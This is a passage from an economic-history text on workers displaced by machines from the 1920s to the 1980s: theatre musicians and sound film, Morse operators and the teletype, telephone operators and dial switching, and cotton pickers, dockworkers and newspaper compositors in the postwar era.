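Musicians in theatres for Black audiences held 12% of these jobs but suffered 17% of the losses, an exposure ratio of about 1.5 within the trade. The main reason was that almost every cinema showing only films dismissed its musicians, while the three theatres that kept large orchestras for live shows all served white audiences.

### What became of the Washington musicians

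The Bureau then tried to trace 101 white musicians who had lost theatre jobs, within about a year of the agreement:

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Another occupation | 21 |
| No work, supported by family | 13 |
| No work and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Not traced | 8 |

Of the 73 whom the Bureau traced within the city, 30% had no work and only 15% had a full-time job in music. Twenty-one had found other occupations, but no longer used a skill that had paid $75 to $90 a week. Another 20 had left the city, some for jobs and others to look for one, so the share without work in the whole group may have been higher or lower than 30%.

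The survey also misses some of the people who lost work because of the change. A few hotels and restaurants dismissed their own players and hired better ones from the theatres. The table lists these theatre musicians as having found work but leaves out the players they replaced.

Radio was the most promising source of new work. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But the 81 players who shared its work in April 1931 earned about $63 each that month, less than a theatre had paid for a week. The union's president estimated that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from radio, compared with the nearly 10,000 theatre jobs lost in two years.

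### Morse operators and the printing telegraph

News agencies sent their reports over telegraph lines to hundreds of newspapers. With Morse code, one operator tapped out the message, and every newspaper on the line needed its own operator to listen and write it down. The printing telegraph, or teletype, had a keyboard like a typewriter's, and pressing a key printed the same letter on every connected machine. A newspaper then needed only an office boy to tear off the paper instead of an operator to write down the message.

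The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1932) and cover the main American news agencies. A circuit here is a connection to a newspaper.

| Year | Circuits | Morse operators | Teletype operators | All operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 933 | 1,114 | 11 | 1,125 |
| 1922 | 1,597 | 1,549 | 67 | 1,616 |
| 1929 | 2,445 | 625 | 229 | 854 |
| 1931 | 2,715 | 586 | 335 | 921 |

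The Bureau calculated that teletype operators were more than fifteen times as productive. In 1931 the agencies' teletype lines had the equivalent of 243 full-time sending positions and 1,937 full-time receiving positions. Morse would have needed an operator at all 2,180. Teletypes also carried about 60 words a minute against 35 for Morse, so the same amount of news would have needed

2,180 × 60 ÷ 35 ≈ 3,737 operators

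instead of 243. The Bureau described the difference, 3,494, as lost employment opportunities. That figure is like Barnett's 36,000 compositors, an estimate of the hand work a machine could replace and not of people who lost jobs. The agencies had never employed half that many Morse operators, and they would hardly have sent so much news if they had needed to hire them.

The actual loss was still severe. Morse jobs fell by 963 between 1922 and 1931, while teletype jobs rose by 268. Even if former Morse operators had taken every new teletype job, about 700 people would have had to leave the agencies. Morse operators also had no special claim to the new jobs, because teletype operators were typists and did not need to know Morse. In this respect they were closer to the bottle blowers than to the compositors.

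Other telegraphers lost work as new equipment spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that changes to the ticker machines that printed stock prices had displaced more Morse operators indirectly than ticker operators directly.

### The argument over machines in the Depression

Küsters and Schneider searched the Google Books collection and found that the phrase "technological unemployment" became common in English-language books during the 1920s and the Depression. One passage in *Unemployment in the United States* asks what thought anyone had given to musicians replaced by recordings, Morse operators replaced by the teletype and printers replaced by automatic typesetters. It accepts that machines brought more goods at lower prices, but objects that "individual wage earners have paid the social costs of technological progress". According to TIME's *Music*, the musicians' union placed advertisements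 showing a robot brutally plucking a harp in some 600 newspapers.

The US government began to measure displacement. The Department of Labor's *Twentieth Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1932) included a section on labour productivity and displacement, which covered the telephone, telegraph and amusement industries. British figures were less informative. Hansard (1931) records that 4,478 musicians were registered as wholly unemployed that June, but the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, could not say how many had lost their work to talking films.

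Economists who thought that growth would absorb displaced workers were following a long tradition. J. R. McCulloch had written a century earlier that an industrious person could easily change occupations, as a cotton weaver could take up wool. The printers gave this view some support, as did the 21 Washington musicians who found other occupations. The bottle blowers fit it much less well, because thousands of them lost a skilled trade while their own industry was expanding. Supporters could still argue that the blowers found work elsewhere. Barnett believed that most had gone into unskilled jobs, but he did not trace them individually.

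Most of the disagreement was about what counted as absorption. A skilled blower who became a labourer still counted as employed in a national total, but by Barnett's measure he had lost most of the value of his training.

The Depression made it harder to tell who was right. A theatre musician might have lost his job because of sound film and then stayed out of work because of the slump, and the Washington survey cannot separate the two effects. Comparing theatre musicians with hotel and restaurant musicians in the same city would not cleanly separate them either, because theatre players had taken some of the hotel players' jobs, so sound film hurt both groups. Choosing Washington, where the slump was milder, reduced the problem but did not remove it. In Syracuse, New York, by contrast, a November 1931 survey reported by the Bureau found that 20% of men able and willing to work had no job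 and another 21% had only part-time work.

Machines are a poor explanation for unemployment on that scale, partly because of the timing. The news agencies shed 924 Morse operators between 1922 and 1929, when the American economy was mostly prosperous, and only 39 more by 1931. Machines displaced people throughout the 1920s without causing mass unemployment, but after 1929 the people they displaced had far fewer jobs to go to.

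## Telephone operators in the United States, 1920–1980

Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies installed dial switching in exchanges that served more than half of the network, replacing most of the local operators there. They converted one city at a time, during both the boom of the 1920s and the Depression, so economists can compare operators whose work disappeared with operators in similar cities who kept their jobs. The women already working as operators were worse off after the change, especially those over 25. Young women who might have become operators mostly found other jobs, although the youngest often found jobs that paid less.

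In 1920 about 135,000 people worked as operators for telephone companies, and 95% of them were women. The companies had first hired men and boys, but in 1878 a Boston company hired the first woman, Emma Nutt. Others soon followed because, according to the Richmond Fed, they found women more polite, more reliable, faster and cheaper. Up to 40% of operators left each year, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that nearly 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

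White American-born women aged 16 to 25 held 68.5% of telephone operator jobs in 1920, about 12 times their share of all American jobs (about 5.6%). Black women had almost no operator jobs to lose, because AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940 and its regional companies served 79% of the country's telephones by the early 1930s.

### The manual switchboard

Each subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange, which served up to about 10,000 subscribers. A light showed the operator that a caller was waiting. She asked for the number and, in a small town, plugged a cord into the socket for the other line. In a city, the "A" operator who answered usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other subscriber and completed the connection. The A operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic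 Obstacles to Automation*, report that at busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. With *N* subscribers it is

*N* × (*N* − 1) ÷ 2

so 1,000 subscribers have about 500,000 possible connections and 45,000 have more than a billion. In their model, Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching as roughly proportional to this number. That probably overstates the growth in labour, since most pairs of subscribers never phone each other.

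In a large city, labour grew faster than the number of subscribers because more calls needed two operators. With a single exchange, one operator could complete every local call. If a city had ten equal exchanges and people called one another at random, nine calls in ten would go to a different exchange. At busy-hour rates, the second (B) operator added about 4 seconds of work to the first (A) operator's 14. City operators also had to learn more exchange names and reach more of the board, so AT&T needed better operators as well as more of them.

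The problem is harder to see nationally. Between 1902 and 1937 the number of telephones rose about tenfold and employment in the industry only about fivefold, partly because many exchanges had dial switching by 1937. But AT&T hired operators from a narrow group, and by 1930 one forecast was that, at the same rate of growth, it would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

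### Dial switching and AT&T's long delay

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverted his calls. Later versions used a telephone with a dial, which let callers make their own local connections. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete the circuit to the right subscriber.

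A few independent companies adopted the system, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Its engineers did not recommend dial switching for large cities until 1917, when they expected it to cut the number of operators there by 70–80%. AT&T put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

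Feigenbaum and Gross think the early delay arose partly because so much of the business depended on operators, who timed calls for billing, helped confused callers and dealt with faults. To do without them, AT&T had to redesign telephones and exchanges, find other ways to bill, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new charges. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. They couldn't enter the name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let people dial the start of the exchange's name.

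The later delay had more to do with city size. Dial switching saved the most in large exchanges, where manual switching was most complicated, but many Americans lived in places with small exchanges. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the smaller ones. The Depression slowed conversions, and wartime limits on copper stopped them. AT&T finished converting its exchanges in June 1978 on Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 residents.

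Mass Moments, a website on Massachusetts history, instead attributes the change to an April 1919 strike by operators, which shut down New England's telephone system and led the company to decide to depend less on them. The strike may have sped up conversion in New England, but AT&T's engineers had recommended dial switching two years earlier. Across the country, Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities with unionised operators were about 9 percentage points more likely to convert by 1940, after allowing for size and other characteristics. A past strike made no clear difference, and population explained nearly ten times as much of the variation as any other factor.

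### Lawrence, Lowell and the family trees

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions using a list from AT&T's archives and local newspaper reports, which they found by going through more than 26,000 pages. Their main analysis covers 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 converted before the April 1940 census. Cities of this size usually switched all at once, in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation.

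Lawrence and Lowell, Massachusetts mill towns ten miles apart and similar in size and industry, illustrate the method. Lawrence switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell kept its manual switchboards until March 1939. The 1930 census came more than five years after the change for women who had been operators in Lawrence in 1920, but before it for those in Lowell. If fewer of the Lawrence women were still operators, the new switches are a likely reason.

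But Lawrence's economy might also have done worse than Lowell's that decade. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore matched each operator with working women from her own neighbourhood who were within five years of her age and had the same race, marital status and family background. A local slump would hurt both groups, so comparing their outcomes would largely remove its effect.

The averages for all the cities show the calculation. In unconverted cities like Lowell, operators were 24.0 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be telephone-company operators ten years later. In converted cities like Lawrence the gap was 15.9 points. The estimated effect of dial switching is

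15.9 − 24.0 = −8.1 percentage points

The ten years are the interval between censuses, not the time since the conversion. A woman at a Lowell switchboard in 1930 counts as affected in 1940, even though dial switching had arrived only a year before. So the average combines women who had just lost their jobs with women who had nearly a decade to recover.

Most of the women changed their surnames when they married, which usually makes women's records hard to link. Feigenbaum and Gross got around this by using FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach census, marriage and birth records to their relatives. Someone who knows that their grandmother married in 1922 can attach both her 1920 and 1930 census entries, even if her surname changed between them.

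This produced linked records for 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, about one in six of those they looked for. People mostly add their own ancestors, so the records probably under-represent women who never had children, who may have been the most likely to make a career at the switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to link, but they could use only what the first census recorded, so they could not adjust for whether a young single woman later had a family. However, women in converted cities were no harder to link than others, and the results were similar for women whose marital status did not change.

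### What the incumbents lost

The effects below are for women who were operators at the first census, grouped by their age at the time. They come from the strictest comparison, between each operator and her own matched neighbours.

| Effect of conversion by the next census | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-company operator (percentage points) | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
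| In paid work (percentage points) | −3.6 | −2.8* | −3.2* | −7.5 |
| Typical pay of her occupation, if working | −5% | −6% | −6% | −3%* |

*\* Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.*

High turnover is the main reason the effect was only 8 points, even though the machines did most of the work of local operators. Most of the women would have left within ten years anyway, many of them to marry, so they had no job to lose when the machines came. Conversion removed about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. The effect must have been larger than 8 points for the women working at the switchboard on the day of conversion, but the census does not identify them.

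Turnover also let companies shrink without dismissing everyone. If 40% of operators leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 36% remain after two years, and companies usually had at least that long to prepare. Someone had to answer calls until the last day, but companies could fill the gaps with temporary staff. They also needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and preferred experienced women for this more complicated work.

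Even so, women over 25 had the most to lose. They were the most likely to have made the job a career, and telephone work was one of the few careers open to them. More than half of the operators over 25 displaced by dial switching were no longer in paid work at the next census. A few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Single women in this age group may have been slightly more likely to marry after a switch to dial, and older operators were somewhat more likely to have moved away.

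*Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering history website ETHW, reports that many former operators took switchboard jobs in office buildings. The number of such jobs nearly doubled in the 1930s. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that conversion to dial made existing operators at most slightly more likely to hold such a job, so most of these jobs must have gone to other women or to operators who would have moved anyway.

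Conversion reduced the occupational pay of affected operators who were still working by about 5% compared with other operators. In unconverted cities, former and current operators who were still working had occupations that paid about 8% more than those of their matched neighbours. Conversion reduced this advantage by between 5% and 6%, leaving the affected operators about 2% ahead of their neighbours. Feigenbaum and Gross write that the occupational pay of affected operators fell by 5% while that of their peers rose by 8%, which sounds like a gap of 13%, but their regression results show a gap of about 5%.

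The American census did not ask about wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross estimated what these women earned in 1920 and 1930 from the 1940 median for women in each occupation. A senior operator who became a junior typist may have lost much more than the difference between the two medians. The estimate also leaves out women who had stopped working. Any who had wanted to keep working lost all their earnings.

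A survey that the US Women's Bureau published in 1933 gives some idea of what these averages miss. As Feigenbaum and Gross describe it, the Bureau questioned 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 worked elsewhere:

- 10 in shops
- 8 in clerical jobs
- 7 on private switchboards
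- 4 in factories
- 4 in other jobs, such as waitressing, nursing and beauty work

That leaves 27, just over a third, most of whom presumably had no paid work. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before, although telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs. The sample is small and has no comparison group, so the effect of dial switching can't be separated from that of the Depression. But it records periods without work that a census taken every ten years would miss.

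### The young women who came next

Conversion to dial service almost closed the occupation to newcomers. The number of young white American-born women working as operators in a city fell immediately by 50–80% and did not recover. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by that group. Because turnover was high, it may also have eliminated a possible first job for 10–15% of the women born in some years.

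To see how later cohorts fared, Feigenbaum and Gross compared women of the same age at successive censuses. In the Massachusetts example, they would subtract the change in young women's employment in Lowell between 1920 and 1930 from the change in Lawrence. The change in Lawrence alone would be badly misleading, since the share of white American-born women aged 16 to 20 in work fell nationwide from 45% in 1920 to 28% in 1940, mainly because more of them stayed at school.

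The study found no fall in employment among women aged 16 to 25. The share in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points after conversion, from an average of about 40%, and there was no clear change in the share who were married or at school. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs had employed only 0.66% of the age group. Even if every one of those women had gone without work, the fall in employment would have been just within the margin of error.

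Better evidence comes from the jobs that young women took instead. These are the changes in the percentage of working women aged 16 to 25 in each occupation:

| Occupation | Change after conversion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

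Some increase was inevitable, because the shares of all occupations must add up to 100%. But if the women had spread across occupations in proportion to existing jobs, secretarial work would have gained only about 0.18 percentage points and restaurant work 0.06. The actual gains were several times larger, which suggests that employers in both fields hired women who would otherwise have become operators.

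Later cohorts kept their employment, but the effect on pay differed by age. In their 2021 summary, Feigenbaum and Gross reported that working women aged 19 to 22 had jobs that paid about as well as before, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paid ones. Secretarial jobs paid about as much as telephone work, but waitressing paid less. In the later study, the typical pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 fell by about 2%.

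### Why their employment held up

Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain the recovery, because charges usually went up after a conversion. AT&T used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher rates to its regulators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, which is far too little to pay for extra staff. The new switches needed technicians, but almost all of them were men.

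Young women might instead have kept their employment by accepting lower wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this in the 1940 census, but they could not rule out a 10% change in wages in either direction. They also found no evidence that would-be operators had pushed other people out of restaurant and office jobs, as Washington's theatre musicians had done to hotel players, since young white women's share of those jobs did not rise. Conversions also did not coincide with a local boom in electrical or motor trades that might have created jobs for other reasons.

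Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers in other industries found new uses for the young women whom telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which they count as new work. A doctor's office hiring its first stenographer would be an example. Their 2020 working-paper version, also called *Answering the Call of Automation*, reported that newspaper advertisements for the growing occupations also increased after conversions.

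This is a plausible account of the secretarial jobs, though it rests partly on ruling out the alternatives. The doctor may have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff, as Feigenbaum and Gross themselves suggest. In that case, dial switching freed workers to fill existing vacancies rather than creating a new kind of job. The explanation covers less than half of the recovery, since restaurants gained more women than offices did and showed no similar move into new industries.

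The recovery depended on local conditions. Young women's employment did fall after conversions in the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Depression. Young women also fared worse in manufacturing cities, probably because factories mostly hired men and there were fewer offices to hire women. Lawrence was a manufacturing town, so its young women may have had a harder time than the national average implies.

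It also helped that operators made up only about 2% of working women in 1920 and lived in towns and cities with shops, offices and restaurants. Hand spinning had employed perhaps one in six British women and children, many of them in villages with little other work in winter. The operators' case is good evidence that a growing city can absorb the loss of one common entry-level job, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a technology displaces a tenth of the workforce or removes several such jobs at once.

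### Operators after 1940

These losses are barely visible in the national number of operators. The figures below come from the census, and the last column covers only telephone companies.

| Year | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers | White American-born women aged 16–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 71.8% |
| 1920 | 134,600 | 5,700 | 68.5% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59.2% |
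| 1940 | 152,700 | 41,200 | 27.8% |

The total number of operators, including those at private switchboards, fell by only 5% in the 1930s. In that decade, the number of telephone-company operators who were young white American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators at those companies rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. A job that young women had done for a few years became one that older women kept, and by 1940 four in ten telephone-company operators were married.

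Growth in telephone use then added more operator jobs than dial switching had removed. According to ETHW, AT&T's operator workforce peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. Well over half of its telephones had dials by then, but customers still needed an operator for long-distance and collect calls. The number of operators fell afterwards, as automatic switching became more sophisticated. Feigenbaum and Gross's data end in 1940, so they cover the loss of entry-level jobs in local service but not this later decline. Women who lost their jobs in the 1950s and 1960s may have fared differently, particularly if they were older and had worked as operators longer.

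## Cotton pickers, dockworkers and newspaper compositors, 1940–1990

Telephone companies switched to dialling without buying their operators' consent. After the Second World War, American longshoremen (dockworkers) and printers at New York's newspapers could shut down their employers' business, so employers paid them to accept new machines. Cotton pickers in the South had no such power, and they lost their work in about two decades with almost no compensation. The dock and newspaper agreements protected most people who already had secure jobs, but did much less for casual workers and nothing for young people who might otherwise have entered these trades.

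### The mechanical cotton picker

Machines harvested almost no American cotton in 1946. The picker that changed this had moistened, barbed spindles that turned among the plants and pulled the cotton out of its pods. The brothers John and Mack Rust had built a promising version in the 1930s, but it lacked a few key features, and the Depression hurt its chances of success. After the war, engineers mounted a one-row picker on the back of a tractor, which the driver steered down the rows in reverse. International Harvester began commercial production in April 1948.

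The mechanical cotton picker spread from west to east, largely because of differences in cost. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse*, compared the costs of hand and machine picking in twelve states. They added the costs of recruiting, housing and transporting workers to the wages for hand picking, and adjusted all figures for inflation.

| Cents per pound of cleaned cotton | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
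|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Western growers bought machines at once. They had large, flat fields and relied partly on migrants, including Mexican contract workers, who were expensive to employ. Growers in the Southeast picked almost entirely by hand through the 1950s, and machine picking did not become consistently cheaper there until 1961.

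Cost was only part of the reason planters mechanized at different times. One plantation at Clarksdale, Mississippi, picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, while a 50,000-acre plantation in Arkansas waited until the late 1950s. Until the late 1950s the best way to thin and weed cotton was by hand, so a planter who bought a mechanical picker still needed workers to hoe earlier in the season. Some planters also kept families on and let their numbers fall by attrition. Once herbicides could kill the weeds, planters had little reason to keep a large workforce.

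### Sharecroppers and seasonal pickers

Many sharecroppers, who farmed land in return for part of the crop, had lost their plots before the picker arrived. The sociologist Neil Fligstein, in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, traces this to a federal programme of the 1930s that reduced cotton acreage. Its payments gave large farm owners the capital to buy tractors. It was then profitable for them to farm bigger tracts with machines and hired labour, and they displaced most of their tenants, both Black and white.

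The mechanical picker took away the harvest work that remained. A tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, whom Grove and Heinicke quote, remembered the machines arriving around 1950 and more coming every year. People who had once picked the whole crop were left with the ends of the rows, and later most had nothing to pick. Another farm worker, Mae Bertha Carter, recalled, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

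Millions of people left the cotton fields after the war, and Black workers were heavily over-represented among them. The federal government had helped to make their labour unnecessary. A 1946 law doubled funding for agricultural research, and public researchers redesigned the whole process of growing cotton around the machine. Proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them relocate failed. In the Mississippi Delta, planters and their allies promised that mechanisation would bring shared prosperity, but Jerome (2020) concludes in *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* that only the ruling elite prospered.

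### Whether machines pushed or wages pulled

Planters often said that workers had left before the machines came. In 1954 one Delta planter after another told researchers that machines had not displaced a single person on their land. In South Carolina, 75 to 100 growers bought mechanical pickers in 1950 in case they ran short of labour, then went on harvesting by hand. If the planters' account is right, better jobs elsewhere drew workers away, and the machines replaced people who had already gone.

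Economists have tested this by estimating the supply of pickers and the demand for them separately. Higher factory wages reduce the supply, because fewer people are willing to pick cotton at a given rate. Cheaper machines reduce the demand. Either change means less hand picking, but pickers' pay rises if supply falls and drops if demand falls.

Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79% of the reduction in hand picking to higher non-farm wages and 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, also emphasised the pull of better jobs. Grove and Heinicke report that he attributed 60% of the decline to that pull and 40% to mechanisation. Holley argued that the mechanical picker had not forced workers off the land and had let the South keep growing cotton after the plantation system ended.

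Pickers' pay is the main evidence against the view that most of them left for better jobs. Between 1949 and 1964, the rate for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31% after inflation, about twice as fast as the price of cotton. If better jobs had been drawing most of these workers away, planters should have had to pay more.

Grove and Heinicke also objected to the earlier method. Peterson and Kislev compared only two causes, so the shares had to add up to 100% however much other causes mattered. Their period began in 1930, eighteen years before farmers could buy a picker, and they used wheat-harvesting charges to estimate what machine picking would have cost in those years. When Grove and Heinicke set up their own model similarly, they too found about three-quarters pull and one-quarter push. But in that version, non-farm wages explained only 26% of the total decline in hand picking,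 and machines 10%.

In their other versions, cheaper machine harvesting explained between 47% and 65% of the decline, and non-farm wages explained little or none of it. Falling cotton prices also contributed, as did the Soil Bank, a federal programme that paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton. In the four years it operated, hand picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual, so some pickers lost their work to government policy rather than to machines.

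These percentages are less precise than they look. Non-farm wages rose along with crop yields, so their effects are hard to separate. Higher yields also meant more cotton to pick, and when the model accounts for this, the measured causes, excluding the Soil Bank, explain less than half of the actual decline. The fall in pay is firmer evidence. It shows that demand for pickers shrank faster than supply after 1949, but not how much of the drop in demand was due to machines.

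The disagreement is partly about dates. Wartime factories and the armed forces turned a surplus of farm labour into a shortage, and the economic historian Gavin Wright describes workers as being pulled off the farms in the 1940s and pushed off in the 1950s. Yang, who studied migration out of the South between 1940 and 1970, found that the resulting scarcity of labour encouraged investment in capital. People who left early for better jobs may therefore have hastened the displacement of those who stayed.

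Some workers who lost harvest work stayed in the South. An earlier study by Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of the migration of the 1950s to the mechanical picker alone. People with more education were more likely to leave, and the old cotton belt still has some of the poorest rural areas in the country. Economists have argued that mechanization had a long-run political benefit, because southern landowners had less reason to block civil rights laws once they no longer needed a large pool of cheap labour. That helped many Black southerners, but it did not replace the lost income of older cotton pickers in 1960.

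### Containers and the port of New York

Longshoremen used to load ships piece by piece. Men on the pier piled sacks and crates on a board or in a sling, a winch lifted the load aboard, and a gang in the hold stowed it by hand. A shipping container is a standard metal box that can be packed far from the port. A crane moves the box between truck, train and ship, so nobody on the dock needs to touch the goods. The historian Joshua Freeman, in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, dates the first commercial container service to 1956, between New York and Puerto Rico. Containers needed special ships and terminals, and in 1966 they still carried only 3% of the port of New York's general cargo.

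| Year | Registered dockworkers, port of New York |
|---|---|
| 1954 | over 35,000 |
| 1970 | 21,600 |
| 1980 | about 13,100 |
| 1989 | about 8,000 |

The workers of 1989 moved 50% more goods than those of 1954, so each handled between six and seven times as much. But containers can't have caused much of the decline in the number of workers before 1966. In 1953 New York and New Jersey had created a Waterfront Commission to fight organised crime on the docks, and it removed from the register men who worked too few hours a year. The others got steadier work and higher incomes, while the men removed lost part of their living to this hiring reform.

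The remaining work moved across the harbour to New Jersey, which had the open land and good road and rail links that container terminals need and Manhattan lacked. New Jersey's share of the port's longshore hirings rose from 18% in 1958 to 78% in 1989. If jobs divided in the same way as hirings, the number of dockworkers on the New York side fell from about 29,000 to fewer than 2,000, while the number in New Jersey stayed at roughly 6,000. Dockworkers willing to travel could follow the work, but the saloons, rope works and ship suppliers of Brooklyn and Manhattan could not, and no agreement compensated them.

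### The West Coast agreement of 1960

Harry Bridges, who led the West Coast longshoremen's union, negotiated the best-known of the dock agreements. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Bridges and his colleagues had realised that they could not hold out against new methods for ever. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the union and employers signed that October, sets out the terms.

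The union gave up rules that had required extra labour. Cargo that arrived on a pallet could now go to the ship without longshoremen unloading and reloading it on the dock. Employers could order heavier sling loads wherever methods had changed, and they no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". The agreement also banned "four-on four-off", in which half the gang apparently rested while the other half worked. It set a minimum gang of eight for ordinary cargo, plus a boss in some ports. Employers had to add four men when the gang loaded by hand and two when it unloaded by hand. The union could still object if the work became too heavy for an individual.

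In return, employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already in it:

5 × 5.5 + 1.5 = $29 million

The fund paid for retirement and other benefits, and it guaranteed longshoremen a certain number of hours' pay a week. The guarantee applied only if the new methods reduced the available work, not if trade declined. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. A strike against the agreement could also cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, nearly a day's share of the $5 million.

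FoundSF puts the savings to employers and the industry at about $200 million over the life of the agreement. If that is right, the dockworkers received about 15 cents for each dollar saved. They also got wage increases, and men over 62 could retire early with a bonus. Cotton pickers received practically none of the savings from mechanization.

The guarantee covered only men who were fully registered in 1960. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* explains that these "A" men had first claim on work. The partly registered "B" men took the jobs left over. They received ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but nothing under the new agreement. Casual workers ranked below both. Employers therefore bought out the rules by paying the A men, who already had the most secure jobs. If the gangs shrank, casual workers and B men were the first to go without work.

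### New York's guaranteed annual income

The dispute lasted longer on the Atlantic coast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1972) records that in late 1958 New York longshoremen refused to handle containers that non-union workers or members of other unions had packed away from the pier. Employers ended the refusal by promising that containers would not eliminate any jobs during the existing contract. The next year, about 70,000 longshoremen struck along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, with containers among the main issues in a new contract.

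After another strike in 1964, the New York union accepted smaller gangs in stages. In return, according to Freeman, employers guaranteed at least 1,600 hours' pay a year, or forty full weeks, to longshoremen who reported regularly to the hiring halls, however little work there was. The money came from a charge on each ton of cargo, so shippers and probably their customers paid for it. The guarantee became the Guaranteed Annual Income, which topped up a man's wages and government benefits, such as unemployment pay, to a fixed minimum. In a later lawsuit brought by longshoremen, the appeals court judge Mahoney described it as a response to widespread unemployment caused by containers.

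Dockworkers on the two coasts had different incentives. A West Coast longshoreman near the end of his career received a bonus for leaving, while a New Yorker had to keep reporting for work to collect his guarantee. The New York guarantee protected income better when cargo moved to another pier, but it probably also kept men in the trade when there was no longer work for them.

Some New York dockworkers were still not covered by the guarantee. Discrimination had confined most Black longshoremen to irregular work, so a guarantee for regular men probably reached fewer of them. Smaller ports on the coast handled too little cargo to afford a guarantee, and the union tried to protect gang sizes there instead.

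### Film, computers and the New York printers

Newspaper compositors set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal, until publishers began to replace the machines with "cold type". A photographic typesetter projected the image of each letter on to film or light-sensitive paper, and workers pasted the printed columns into pages and photographed them to make printing plates. A computer could work out where each line should break. Once reporters typed their stories into the same system, nobody had to type them again, and most of the compositor's job disappeared.

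New York's printers held this off for more than a decade. Their union, nicknamed "Big Six", had members among the foremen and could in effect veto new equipment. A strike and lockout in 1962–63 stopped most of the city's daily papers for 114 days and ended with a ban on layoffs caused by automatic typesetting tape. When the New York Post later tried to install a computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*, and the publisher abandoned the machine. According to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, Big Six set the pace for printers across the country.

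The union's position weakened in 1974, when managers at the Daily News produced the paper without printers during a dispute. After an eighteen-day lockout, the union signed an eleven-year contract with the News and The New York Times. The contract let both papers automate as much as they liked and shrink their workforces by attrition. In exchange, every regular printer and full-time substitute received a job for life and six months' paid leave, and those who agreed to retire received a $2,500 bonus. The members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*.

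History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts the number of protected workers at 1,785, including 810 at the Times. The Times still had 160 Linotype machines when it printed its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978. Freeman describes the composing rooms as "ghost towns" within a few years.

London's newspaper printers also had strong unions, but they lost their jobs at once. In January 1986 about 5,500 production workers at Rupert Murdoch's News International, the publisher of The Times and The Sun, went on strike after talks about a new plant at Wapping broke down. The company dismissed them and moved its papers to Wapping, where it had already installed computer typesetting and recruited members of the electricians' union to run the plant. The printers picketed for about a year and did not get their jobs back.

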